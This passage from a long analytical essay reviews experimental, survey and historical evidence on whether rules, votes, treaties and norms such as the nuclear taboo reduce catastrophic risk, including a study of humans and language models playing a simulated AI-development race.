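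A rule such as a limit on global warming is therefore more likely to work if crossing the limit is known to be disastrous. When scientists can give only a wide range for the danger point, as is usually the case, governments may agree on the target and still not do enough to meet it. Barrett and Dannenberg think this has happened with climate change.

### Votes that bind everyone

In both experiments, the people who pay too little suffer the loss themselves. But people can also leave a disaster to later generations, who have no way to reward or punish them. Oliver Hauser and colleagues studied this problem in *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), using volunteers recruited online. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group of five if they took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, every later group got nothing.

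When players decided individually how much to take from a shared pool, they almost always destroyed it. Most were willing to take a sustainable amount, but a minority took far more. In another version, each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median (middle) proposal. These groups consistently preserved the pool, but voting failed when it bound only some of the players.

The pool's chance of survival depends heavily on how many players a vote binds. Suppose each player has a 30 percent chance of wanting 20 units and otherwise wants 10. If all five decide alone, a single player who wants 20 can ruin the pool for everybody, as in the unilateralist's curse, and the probability that it survives is 17 percent. If a vote binds all five, the pool survives as long as at least three want 10 units, which raises the probability to 84 percent. If the vote binds three players and the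 other two take what they like, the probability is 38 percent.

The experiment is good evidence that a majority will accept a sacrifice for people they will never meet if nobody can escape it. This is a more hopeful view of voters than Persson and Savulescu's. But the sacrifice was small, and the players knew what would happen if they took too much. The computer also enforced the vote perfectly, which no world body can do to an outvoted country.

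### Representatives who pay too little

Countries usually negotiate through representatives, who also have to please their own voters. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, added elections to the collective-risk game. The experiment had 15 groups of six players, 15 groups of 18, and 15 groups of 18 divided into six "countries" of three, each with one representative who paid for all three. Every group played the game three times, with a 90 percent chance of loss if it failed. The experimenters picked the representatives at random for the first game, and after that the countries could re-elect or replace them.

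In the first game, 60 percent of the six-player groups reached the target, compared with 33 percent each for the groups with representatives and the groups of 18. Voters then tended to re-elect the representatives who had paid least. Re-elected representatives who had paid less than a fair share did so again in 34 of 42 cases.

Other players increasingly covered the shortfall, so this did not ruin the groups. Milinski and colleagues call the selfish players' strategy extortion. A representative who refuses to pay a fair share leaves the others to choose between paying more and probably losing everything, and by the third game many had learned to pay more. Across all three kinds of group, the success rate rose from 40 percent in the first game to 67 percent in the third.

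Elections therefore rewarded people who put the group at risk, and those people pressed others into rescuing it. The evidence that representatives reduce success is weak because the differences in success rates could be due to chance, although representatives did contribute significantly less than the six-player groups in the first game. The improvement with practice is also less reassuring because a civilisation that fails to prevent a catastrophe may not get the second attempt that groups had after losing the first game.

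### Messages, rewards and punishments

Even very limited communication can help a group. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), 351 students in China played the collective-risk game in groups of three, seven or eleven, with a 50 percent chance of loss. In about half the groups, players could answer a few yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to succeed, and see one another's answers.

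| Group size | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

The messages helped because the more generous players kept paying after a bad start instead of giving up. Committed free riders paid little with or without them. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in northern China and again with volunteers from 33 countries, and got nearly the same success rates. The result for large groups is the least certain because it comes from only eight groups with messages and eight without, so the apparent doubling probably amounts to one extra success. It also matters most for global agreements, which involve many more than eleven parties.

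None of these experiments included a fine or a reward. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) studied both in a collective-risk game, using a mathematical model instead of volunteers. The simulated players either cooperate by paying a tenth of their money or pay nothing, and they tend to copy whoever earns more. An institution with a fixed budget can reward those who pay or punish those who don't.

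In the model, rewards are better for starting cooperation and punishments are better for maintaining it, partly because the institution's budget is fixed. In one example, a group of ten has a budget of 0.25, and contributing costs each player 0.1. If only one player contributes, a reward of 0.25 more than covers the cost. If nine contribute, each gets less than 0.03, which changes little. Punishment is strongest when most players contribute, because a single offender loses 0.25 while nine offenders would lose less than 0.03 each. The institution does best by rewarding players until half the population cooperates, then switching to punishment.

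In the model, if the risk of disaster is low and the institution can't tell how many people are cooperating, it is better to continue rewards for too long than to stop them too soon. But real penalties need not shrink as the number of offenders grows. A treaty could set the same fine for every country, which would reduce the advantage of rewards at the start. Góis and colleagues also note that punishment is very difficult to implement in international agreements.

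### People in an AI race

The theoretical race models predict that competitors will neglect safety, but few experiments have tested this in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the task. They played in pairs, each representing a company that was developing a technology:

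- In every round, each player chooses a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move advances the player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also pays more in that round.
- After the fifth round, and after every later one, the game ends with a probability of 20 percent.
- Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players are level, they share the prize.
- A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the version. The loser faces no such risk.

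From the second round onwards, players made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 0.1, and 56 percent of the time when it was 0.6 or 0.9. This difference was statistically significant, but it may not be due to the risk alone, because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 0.1 version later and a much larger share of its players came from South Africa. Before collecting any data, they had predicted that people would play more safely at 0.9 than at 0.6, but they found no significant difference. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played, but the results didn't support this either.

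The game's rules may explain why raising the maximum chance of a setback from 0.6 to 0.9 did so little. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always moves safely, a player can win with a single unsafe move, which carries only a ninth of the maximum chance of a setback. That player earns about 99 points on average when the maximum is 0.9 and about 103 when it is 0.6, whereas each player earns 59 if both always move safely. At either level of risk, a player therefore scores more by moving unsafely once, provided the opponent never does.

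Players also tended to follow their opponents, which was the clearest of the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han found. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

The effect of falling behind is less certain. When both players had just moved safely, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate reverses, with players who were ahead more likely to move unsafely again. Nobody had predicted any of this, and the researchers warn that the patterns don't establish cause and effect. A new experiment could test for a causal effect by putting some players behind at random.

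The experiment included no rules or sanctions. Players could not make agreements, and nobody inspected them or fined them for unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing transparency, monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown in later work. Every player also had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everybody. The experiment is some evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another, but it doesn't show that any particular norm would stop it.

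### Language models in the same race

A few weeks later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). If the models behaved like people, researchers could use them to test many rules cheaply before trying the best ones on volunteers.

The AI models didn't behave much like people. In the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. Among the seven models in the main comparison, the figure ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but its pattern of moves was different. A computer program sorted the games into eleven common patterns, and the human players' games included all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two.

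The models also reacted strongly to wording. Describing the company's executive as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious person raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost unrelated to how they played. For an AI system that makes decisions for a company, a sentence in its instructions might therefore matter more than a change in the penalties it faces, though this experiment did not compare the two.

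It is also doubtful whether every model understood the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. This model was not one of the seven, and larger ones may do better. Still, a choice of "safe" means little if the model can't tell what the choice leads to. As in the human experiment, the game included no regulation and no harm to outsiders, so the results are not direct evidence of which rules would make a real race safer.

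### From players to governments and companies

Success rates in these games can differ greatly under nearly the same rules. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the collective-risk game with 324 visitors, aged 11 to 73, at a fair in Barcelona (*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, 2018). The target was again €120 and the chance of loss 90 percent. Every group succeeded, compared with half of the student groups in 2008. The visitors paid generously from the start, whereas the students had held back until the last rounds.

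The visitors may have been more cooperative people, or may have behaved better because researchers were standing nearby. They also knew that their payments would go towards planting trees, although the students' payments had also gone to a climate cause, a newspaper advertisement. Whatever the reason, the figure of one half is not an estimate of humanity's chance of solving such a problem. The effect of changing a rule within one experiment is more trustworthy, especially if it has been replicated in other countries, as the effect of messages has.

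In some of the Barcelona groups, players began with different amounts, from €20 to €60, and the poorest gave up 71 percent of their money while the richest gave up 47 percent. A group can therefore avoid the disaster while sharing the cost in a way that real countries might refuse to accept. Vicens and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, groups with unequal wealth succeeded less often, but did better when players could announce what they intended to pay.

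The small stakes are a weakness, but it is hard to say which way they bias the results. A student who loses €40 is no worse off than before the experiment, whereas a government that fails to prevent a catastrophe loses far more, which ought to make it more careful. But safety also requires larger sacrifices from a government, and the politicians who make them may have left office before anyone sees the benefit.

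Players also know the probability of disaster, which governments don't, and this probably makes the games too optimistic. In the 2008 experiment, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, but only one in ten did when it was 50 percent. A government that listens to the more sceptical experts may behave as if it faced the lower risk. However, governments can negotiate for years, build reputations and restrict trade with countries that don't cooperate, none of which the players could do.

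Another difference is that most of these games have a single threshold between safety and disaster. In the game, a group that can no longer reach €120 has no reason to pay another euro, whereas a country that has missed the 1.5°C target still has good reason to cut its emissions, because 1.6°C of warming would do much less damage than 4°C. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* nonetheless defends the single threshold as a description of climate change, on the grounds that the world either keeps warming to 1.5°C or fails to.

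The games resemble the real world even less when a single person or company could cause the danger. In the collective-risk game, generous players can make up for selfish ones, but extra care by others can't make up for the release of a deadly virus. Hauser's pool is a closer comparison because one greedy player can ruin it, and in that experiment only a rule that bound everyone was reliable.

### Does a taboo restrain the public?

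Political scientists have used survey experiments to study moral norms against mass killing, which games with small sums of money can't test. In these experiments, people read different versions of an invented news story and say what they would support. Most of this work concerns the nuclear taboo. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some scholars attribute this to a moral norm so strong that leaders don't consider breaking it. If the public shares this norm, a leader who broke it would also lose political support.

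In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans about a hypothetical terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons. The researchers varied how likely each kind of attack was to succeed.

| Chance of success, nuclear attack | Chance of success, conventional attack | Preferred the nuclear attack |
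|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 19% |
| 90% | 70% | About 39% |
| 90% | 45% | About 51% |

These differences more than doubled support, though they should have had little effect if people regarded nuclear weapons as unthinkable. Most people preferred conventional weapons when both worked equally well, so they had some aversion to nuclear ones, but many set it aside for a military advantage. Those who opposed the nuclear attack mainly worried that it would set a precedent for other countries, which is more a practical objection than a moral one.

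In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to consider a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and support fell only to about 48 percent when it would kill 2 million.

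Later studies have partly confirmed these results. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar surveys in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found considerable support in all four countries for nuclear strikes that had a military advantage. But in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated a question from the Iran study about the conventional bombing of a city, and varied the wording to bring in law and ethics. They concluded that Americans do believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that approval of the bombing depends heavily on how the question is worded. A norm may therefore have more influence in a real crisis, where lawyers, allies and journalists would keep mentioning it, than in a survey that leaves it out.

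A norm can also restrain leaders when the public doesn't share it. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines records of Cold War games in which American officials and military officers acted out international crises. The players were generally very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. As in surveys, no lives were at stake, but the players were much closer than survey respondents to the people who would make the decision. Their reluctance may have come from fear of retaliation as well as from a moral norm, and the records aren't enough to fully separate the two.

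The surveys are strong evidence against the claim that public horror would stop a president who saw a military advantage in a nuclear strike. They are much weaker evidence about the probability of nuclear war, which also depends on what leaders and officers believe, on what they expect an enemy to do, and on accidents and false alarms, which public disapproval would not prevent.

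## What treaty records and modelled alternatives show

Nobody can rerun the decades since 1945 without the nuclear taboo to see what difference it made. Studies of real treaties and laws all face this difficulty. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and they mostly do it in one of these ways:

- They compare countries that have the rule with countries that don't, and adjust for measurable differences such as wealth.
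- They look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not for others. If accidents fall from 10 to 6 a year in a region where a new rule applies, and from 10 to 8 in a similar region where it doesn't, the rule gets credit for preventing two accidents a year, not four.
- They simulate the missing history on a computer. This works best when the danger follows known physical laws.

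Comparing countries is the most obvious method, but it can mislead badly because countries choose which treaties to join.

### Countries that would have behaved anyway

Suppose that 60 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 40 are tempted, each with a 10 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme. All 60 uninterested countries join a treaty that changes nobody's behaviour, since they give up nothing by joining, and so do 10 of the tempted ones. The average member then has a 1.4 percent chance per year of starting a programme, compared with 10 percent for a non-member. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the treaty cut the risk by six-sevenths.

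This problem is called selection. Political scientists have debated it in detail over a rule unrelated to catastrophe, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict everyday payments to foreigners. Between 1967 and 1997, members that had accepted it restricted payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for members that hadn't. The political scientist Beth Simmons allowed for conditions she could measure and found an effect of up to 27 percentage points, smaller than that 50-point gap.

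In reply, von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that selection also explained much of the remaining difference. The share of future signatories that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually waited until governments had lifted their restrictions before urging them to sign. She also suspected that a commitment to liberal economic policies, which cannot be measured directly, made governments both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, whatever the treaty said. She built a statistical model to allow for hidden causes like this, and concluded that the legal obligation had little effect of its own.

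Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen out countries that don't mean to comply and still restrain those that join. A government that meant to keep its promise may later be tempted to break it, and will try harder to keep it if its reputation is at stake. They added that governments may lift restrictions early because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the improvement before signing. They found that most of the gap between the two estimates came from different ways of handling time in the statistics, and only a little from selection.

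| Method | How much less often signatories restrict payments |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 50 percentage points |
| Simmons, allowing for measured conditions | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, allowing for hidden causes as well | About 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins, comparing closely matched cases | Close to Simmons's figure |

Careful researchers using the same 3,100 observations disagreed by a factor of two. Evidence about weapons programmes is much scarcer, and governments try to hide it.

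Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. Some researchers found that countries that sign human rights treaties commit more abuses than countries that don't. Washington Monthly reports that the political scientist Yonatan Lupu estimated how favourably each state viewed such treaties and argued that selection probably explains the pattern. Later studies found improvements after ratification, but Chilton and Posner (2018) argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* that these may reflect long-term trends that would have continued anyway. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* describes how frustration with this sort of evidence has led some scholars to run experiments instead. Experiments can show whether hearing about a treaty changes people's opinions, but not whether ratifying it changes what a government does.

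### A review of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to find out whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Steven Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 they considered of higher quality.

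The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, pollution and child labour. To put the results on one scale, Hoffman and colleagues converted each into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). They then averaged these within each of six fields.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies linked to more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they would face few consequences for breaking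 it. But nearly every country has ratified the convention, so there are hardly any non-members to compare with, and the results depend heavily on how researchers allowed for trends.

Among treaties outside trade and finance, Hoffman and colleagues compared those with and without procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. This is discouraging for agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because each extra country demands a concession.

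Adding penalties to a weak treaty might not make it work. Countries accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply, so treaties with enforcement may have more willing members. This willingness may also explain why studies measured larger effects at signing than at ratification, and none when a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change governments' attitudes, but Von Stein's evidence suggests that governments often reform first and sign afterwards.

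The review has other weaknesses as a guide to catastrophic risk:

- It covers few treaties. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, puts the number at 53 in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, out of more than 250,000 in existence. Poirier and Hoffman say themselves that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.
- A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect shows up in the data, not how large it is. If a treaty cuts deaths by 2 percent with a standard error of half a point, it scores 4. If it cuts deaths by 20 percent with a standard error of 15 points, it scores only 1.3.
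- An average can hide a large success among many failures. One treaty that prevents a global disaster is worth more than a hundred that achieve nothing.

The review is therefore good evidence that signing a treaty often changes little, and weak evidence about what any particular treaty has done.

### The world without the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best candidate for a treaty that greatly reduced a global danger. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

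In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated these gases and their production grew by 3 percent a year. The model combined atmospheric chemistry with winds and temperatures.

| Year | Result in the simulated world |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17% of the world's ozone has gone, compared with 1980 |
| 2053 to 2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing |
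| 2060 | Sunburn-causing radiation has more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes in summer |
| 2065 | 67% of the world's ozone has gone |

In the simulation, ozone over the tropics collapses suddenly, when rising air cools that part of the atmosphere enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Until about 2053, ozone readings over the tropics would have stayed steady, despite heavy losses near the poles.

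CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The 2009 simulation left out their effect on sea surface temperature, as the geology blog all-geo points out in *It's official*. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), Paul Young and colleagues estimated that without the treaty, the world would be about 2.5°C warmer by the end of this century, on top of the warming from other causes. The gases themselves account for about 1.7°C of this. The rest arises because extra ultraviolet radiation damages plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. The 2022 scientific assessment of ozone depletion by the UN and the World Meteorological Organization gives 0.5 to 1°C of avoided warming by mid-century.

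These figures depend on assuming steady growth. At 3 percent a year, production would be ten times as high in 2065 as in 1987, while at 1 percent it would only have doubled. Governments are also unlikely to have done nothing for eighty years as skin cancers multiplied. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans by 1978, nine years before the treaty. In a 1997 study of the first cuts, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that countries had mostly made reductions that already served their own interests. A more realistic baseline would be a world that acted some years later and less completely. Delay would still have done lasting harm, because the main CFCs stay in the air for about fifty to a hundred years.

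The evidence for the Montreal Protocol is nonetheless stronger than a comparison of members and non-members could provide. The chemistry is well understood, and instruments have measured CFC levels falling in the atmosphere, so the improvement can't be an artefact of which countries chose to join. It is still disputed how much of the improvement scientific warnings and national laws would have produced on their own. The protocol originally required only a halving of CFC production, and those first cuts may have been easy, but governments later used it to agree on a complete phase-out that included poorer countries.

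Several conditions helped:

- A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter, so governments had few firms to watch.
- Substitutes were within reach, and the companies that made CFCs could profit from selling them.
- Members agreed to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The more countries joined, the more it cost to stay out.
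- Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid for their conversion to other chemicals.

Monitoring helped as well. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years. Air samples had revealed the violation, and the damage was small.

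Few other dangers combine these conditions. Almost everyone burns fossil fuels, and a weapons ban can't rely on manufacturers earning more from a substitute. Many of the substitutes for CFCs are, like CFCs, strong greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree in 2016 to cut them too.

Newman and colleagues simulated the atmosphere but not harvests or governments, so their results don't give a probability that ozone loss would have killed a large share of humanity. Still, a world with a third of its ozone left would have been far more dangerous for people and crops, and the treaty has kept ozone loss far below that level.

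### The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their nuclear materials. In the treaty's first fifty years, only North Korea withdrew, and no country built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Supporters of the treaty argue that inspection makes cheating riskier and reassures each country about its neighbours.

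Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could have a good record because states that did not want nuclear weapons were more likely to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, based on the country's characteristics, including an estimate of its preferences. They then matched cases that were similar on these measures but differed in whether the country had joined. In the matched cases, the estimated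 probability that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

That is nearly a sixfold difference, close to the sevenfold one that selection alone produced in the invented example above. Whether the treaty explains it depends on whether the matching worked. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide the evidence researchers would need to match it correctly. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how sensitive their finding was to hidden differences and concluded that only a quite large one would reverse it.

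CSIS calls theirs the most credible statistical estimate so far but doubts that any such study can settle the question. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons, some wanted them but gave in to pressure, and some began to want them after an earlier government had ratified the treaty. All of them have reason to claim that they never wanted them. Researchers also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended. Because so few countries have built nuclear weapons, reclassifying one or two can change a study's result.

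Comparing members with non-members could also make the treaty's effect look too small. If a country outside the treaty gives up its programme because its rival has joined and accepted inspection, the treaty has prevented proliferation, but the matched comparison can't detect this and counts the success in favour of non-members.

Even with a precise estimate of proliferation, estimating the risk of catastrophe would require knowing how much each new nuclear-armed state changes that risk. Nine such states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while twenty would form 190. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but each new arsenal also adds to the chances of accident and theft. Most specialists think the spread of nuclear weapons would increase the danger, though the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the weapons make their owners cautious, so their slow spread might reduce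 war. If most specialists are right, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures are even roughly correct, the treaty has probably lowered the risk of nuclear war, but these data do not show by how much.

### Protection that moved the harm

A rule can work as intended and still cause harm somewhere else. This differs from risk compensation because it doesn't require anyone to become more careless.

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi treated the price increases as a natural experiment, since they were larger in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. People in those regions used less electricity, and more of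 them died in very cold weather. The economists attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices, in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If deaths occurred at the same rate in the rest of the country, the total would be about 4,600.

Other estimates use different causes and baselines, so they can't simply be added. *Energy Saving May Kill* (Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, 2023) attributes thousands of deaths a year to the government's campaigns to save electricity, mainly because people used less air conditioning in hot weather. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) estimated that Japan and Germany could have prevented 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels and keeping their nuclear output. That baseline favours nuclear power because it assumes that reactors would have replaced coal and gas, when the practical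 alternative may have been to keep both.

The estimates based on prices are also disputable. Fuel prices and the exchange rate affected electricity bills too, and the earthquake and tsunami had disrupted much else in the country. If these influences varied between regions in the same way as reliance on nuclear power, the study's estimate of deaths caused by the closures would be too high.

A fair judgement also counts the accidents that the closures prevented. Suppose running the reactors carried a 1 percent chance per year of another accident that would kill 2,000 people, mostly through a badly managed evacuation. The closures would then save an average of 20 lives a year but cause about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities alone. The comparison would favour closure if the chance of an accident were twenty times higher, or if a worse accident near Tokyo were possible. Inspecting the reactors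 and quickly reopening the safest ones might have greatly reduced both dangers.

The 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel shifted harm in a less obvious way. On 1 January that year, the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, lowered the maximum from 3.5 to 0.5 percent. Sulphur from ships forms fine particles that damage the lungs and heart. Before the rule took effect, Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues (2018) estimated that it would cut early deaths from ship pollution by about a third, or more than 100,000 a year.

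The same particles reflect sunlight and brighten clouds over the ocean, so they had been offsetting some of the warming from greenhouse gases. In Skow's terms, the rule removed a safeguard already in use, although nobody had designed it as one. Sofiev and colleagues foresaw this effect too. Scientists disagree about its size, which they measure in watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. By a common rule of thumb, one extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about half a degree over a few decades.

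| Study | Extra heat (watts per square metre) | Approximate warming by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Skeie and colleagues (2024) | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.05°C |
| Gettelman and colleagues (2024) | 0.12 | 0.06°C |
| Yuan and colleagues (2024) | 0.2, over the oceans | Up to 0.1°C |
| Hansen and colleagues (2025) | 0.5 | 0.25°C |

The climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues give an estimate well above the others. They infer it partly from a recent fall in how much sunlight the Earth reflects, which may also have other causes, such as cleaner air in China and changes in clouds as the planet warms. At the low end, Duncan Watson-Parris and colleagues (2025) concluded that the effect on surface temperature is too small to distinguish from natural variation. Most of the studies imply that the rule brought warming forward by a few years at most.

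Neither case shows a rise in the probability of global catastrophe. The reactor closures may have killed thousands of people in one country, and the fuel rule probably added less than a tenth of a degree to global warming while preventing many deaths from pollution.

### What a clean record can prove

All these studies rely on records that somebody lived to write. Nobody can find a past catastrophe that killed everyone, so a history without one may say less about safety than it seems to. The astronomer Milan Ćirković illustrates the point with a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the probability that a certain disaster happened during some past period, and Q the probability that humanity would survive it. Among the histories that leave observers, the share that includes the disaster is

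PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this share is only about 9 percent. Observers who took it for the true probability would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier, and if nobody could survive it, no observer would find one in the record, however likely it had been.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, applies this argument to fears that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. Physicists had offered reassurance by pointing out that similar collisions occur in nature and the Earth is still here. Tegmark and Bostrom reply that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival proves little. They use its age instead. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history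 of the universe, before many had been destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late, so they calculate that such catastrophes strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. This bound applies only to dangers that don't depend on human activity, so it doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered viruses.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the underlying argument. He denies that our inability to observe our own extinction biases the historical record in the way that survivorship biases an ordinary sample. On this view, survival is evidence of low risk, because low risk makes survival more likely. In a well-known example, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed any other outcome.

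The disagreement matters less for most of the dangers that norms govern, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave many survivors to record it. Suppose there are only two possibilities, equally likely at the start. Either the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 percent, or it is 1 percent. The probability of eighty years without a war is then 92 percent at the lower risk and 45 percent at the higher. How far those years should raise our confidence in the lower risk depends on how we treat survival:

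| How to treat survival | Probability that the lower risk is the true one |
|---|---|
| Survival is evidence like any other | 67% |
| Only survivors count, and a war would kill half of humanity | 61% |
| Only survivors count, and a war would kill everyone | 50% |

Even if survival counts fully as evidence, eighty years without a nuclear war raise the probability only from 50 to 67 percent. By the usual statistical standard, those years rule out a constant yearly risk above about 3.7 percent, but a yearly risk of 3 percent would still make a nuclear war more likely than not within the next 25 years.

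## What case histories of accidents, weapons and experiments show

Eighty years without a nuclear war could be due to good rules or good luck. Historians and sociologists can partly tell the two apart by studying individual accidents and near-accidents. They can use memos, logs and interviews to work out which safeguard failed, which held, and why people thought they were acting safely. A case history can therefore establish how a rule made an accident more or less likely.

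Case histories of accidents can't establish how often lapses such as waived safety rules lead to disaster, because investigators usually study an organisation after something has gone wrong. Even if managers had waived a safety rule before each of ten disasters, waivers might be just as common where nothing goes wrong. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the American Space Shuttle had just over 4,000 components rated as critical to its survival, and that at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. Finding a waiver behind a Shuttle accident would therefore prove very little by itself.

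Near-accidents are even harder to count. Bennett points out that the people involved have reasons to underreport them and occasionally to exaggerate them. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* covers only a fraction of the false alarms reported on the American side, and many others on both sides are probably still secret.

### Perrow's normal accidents

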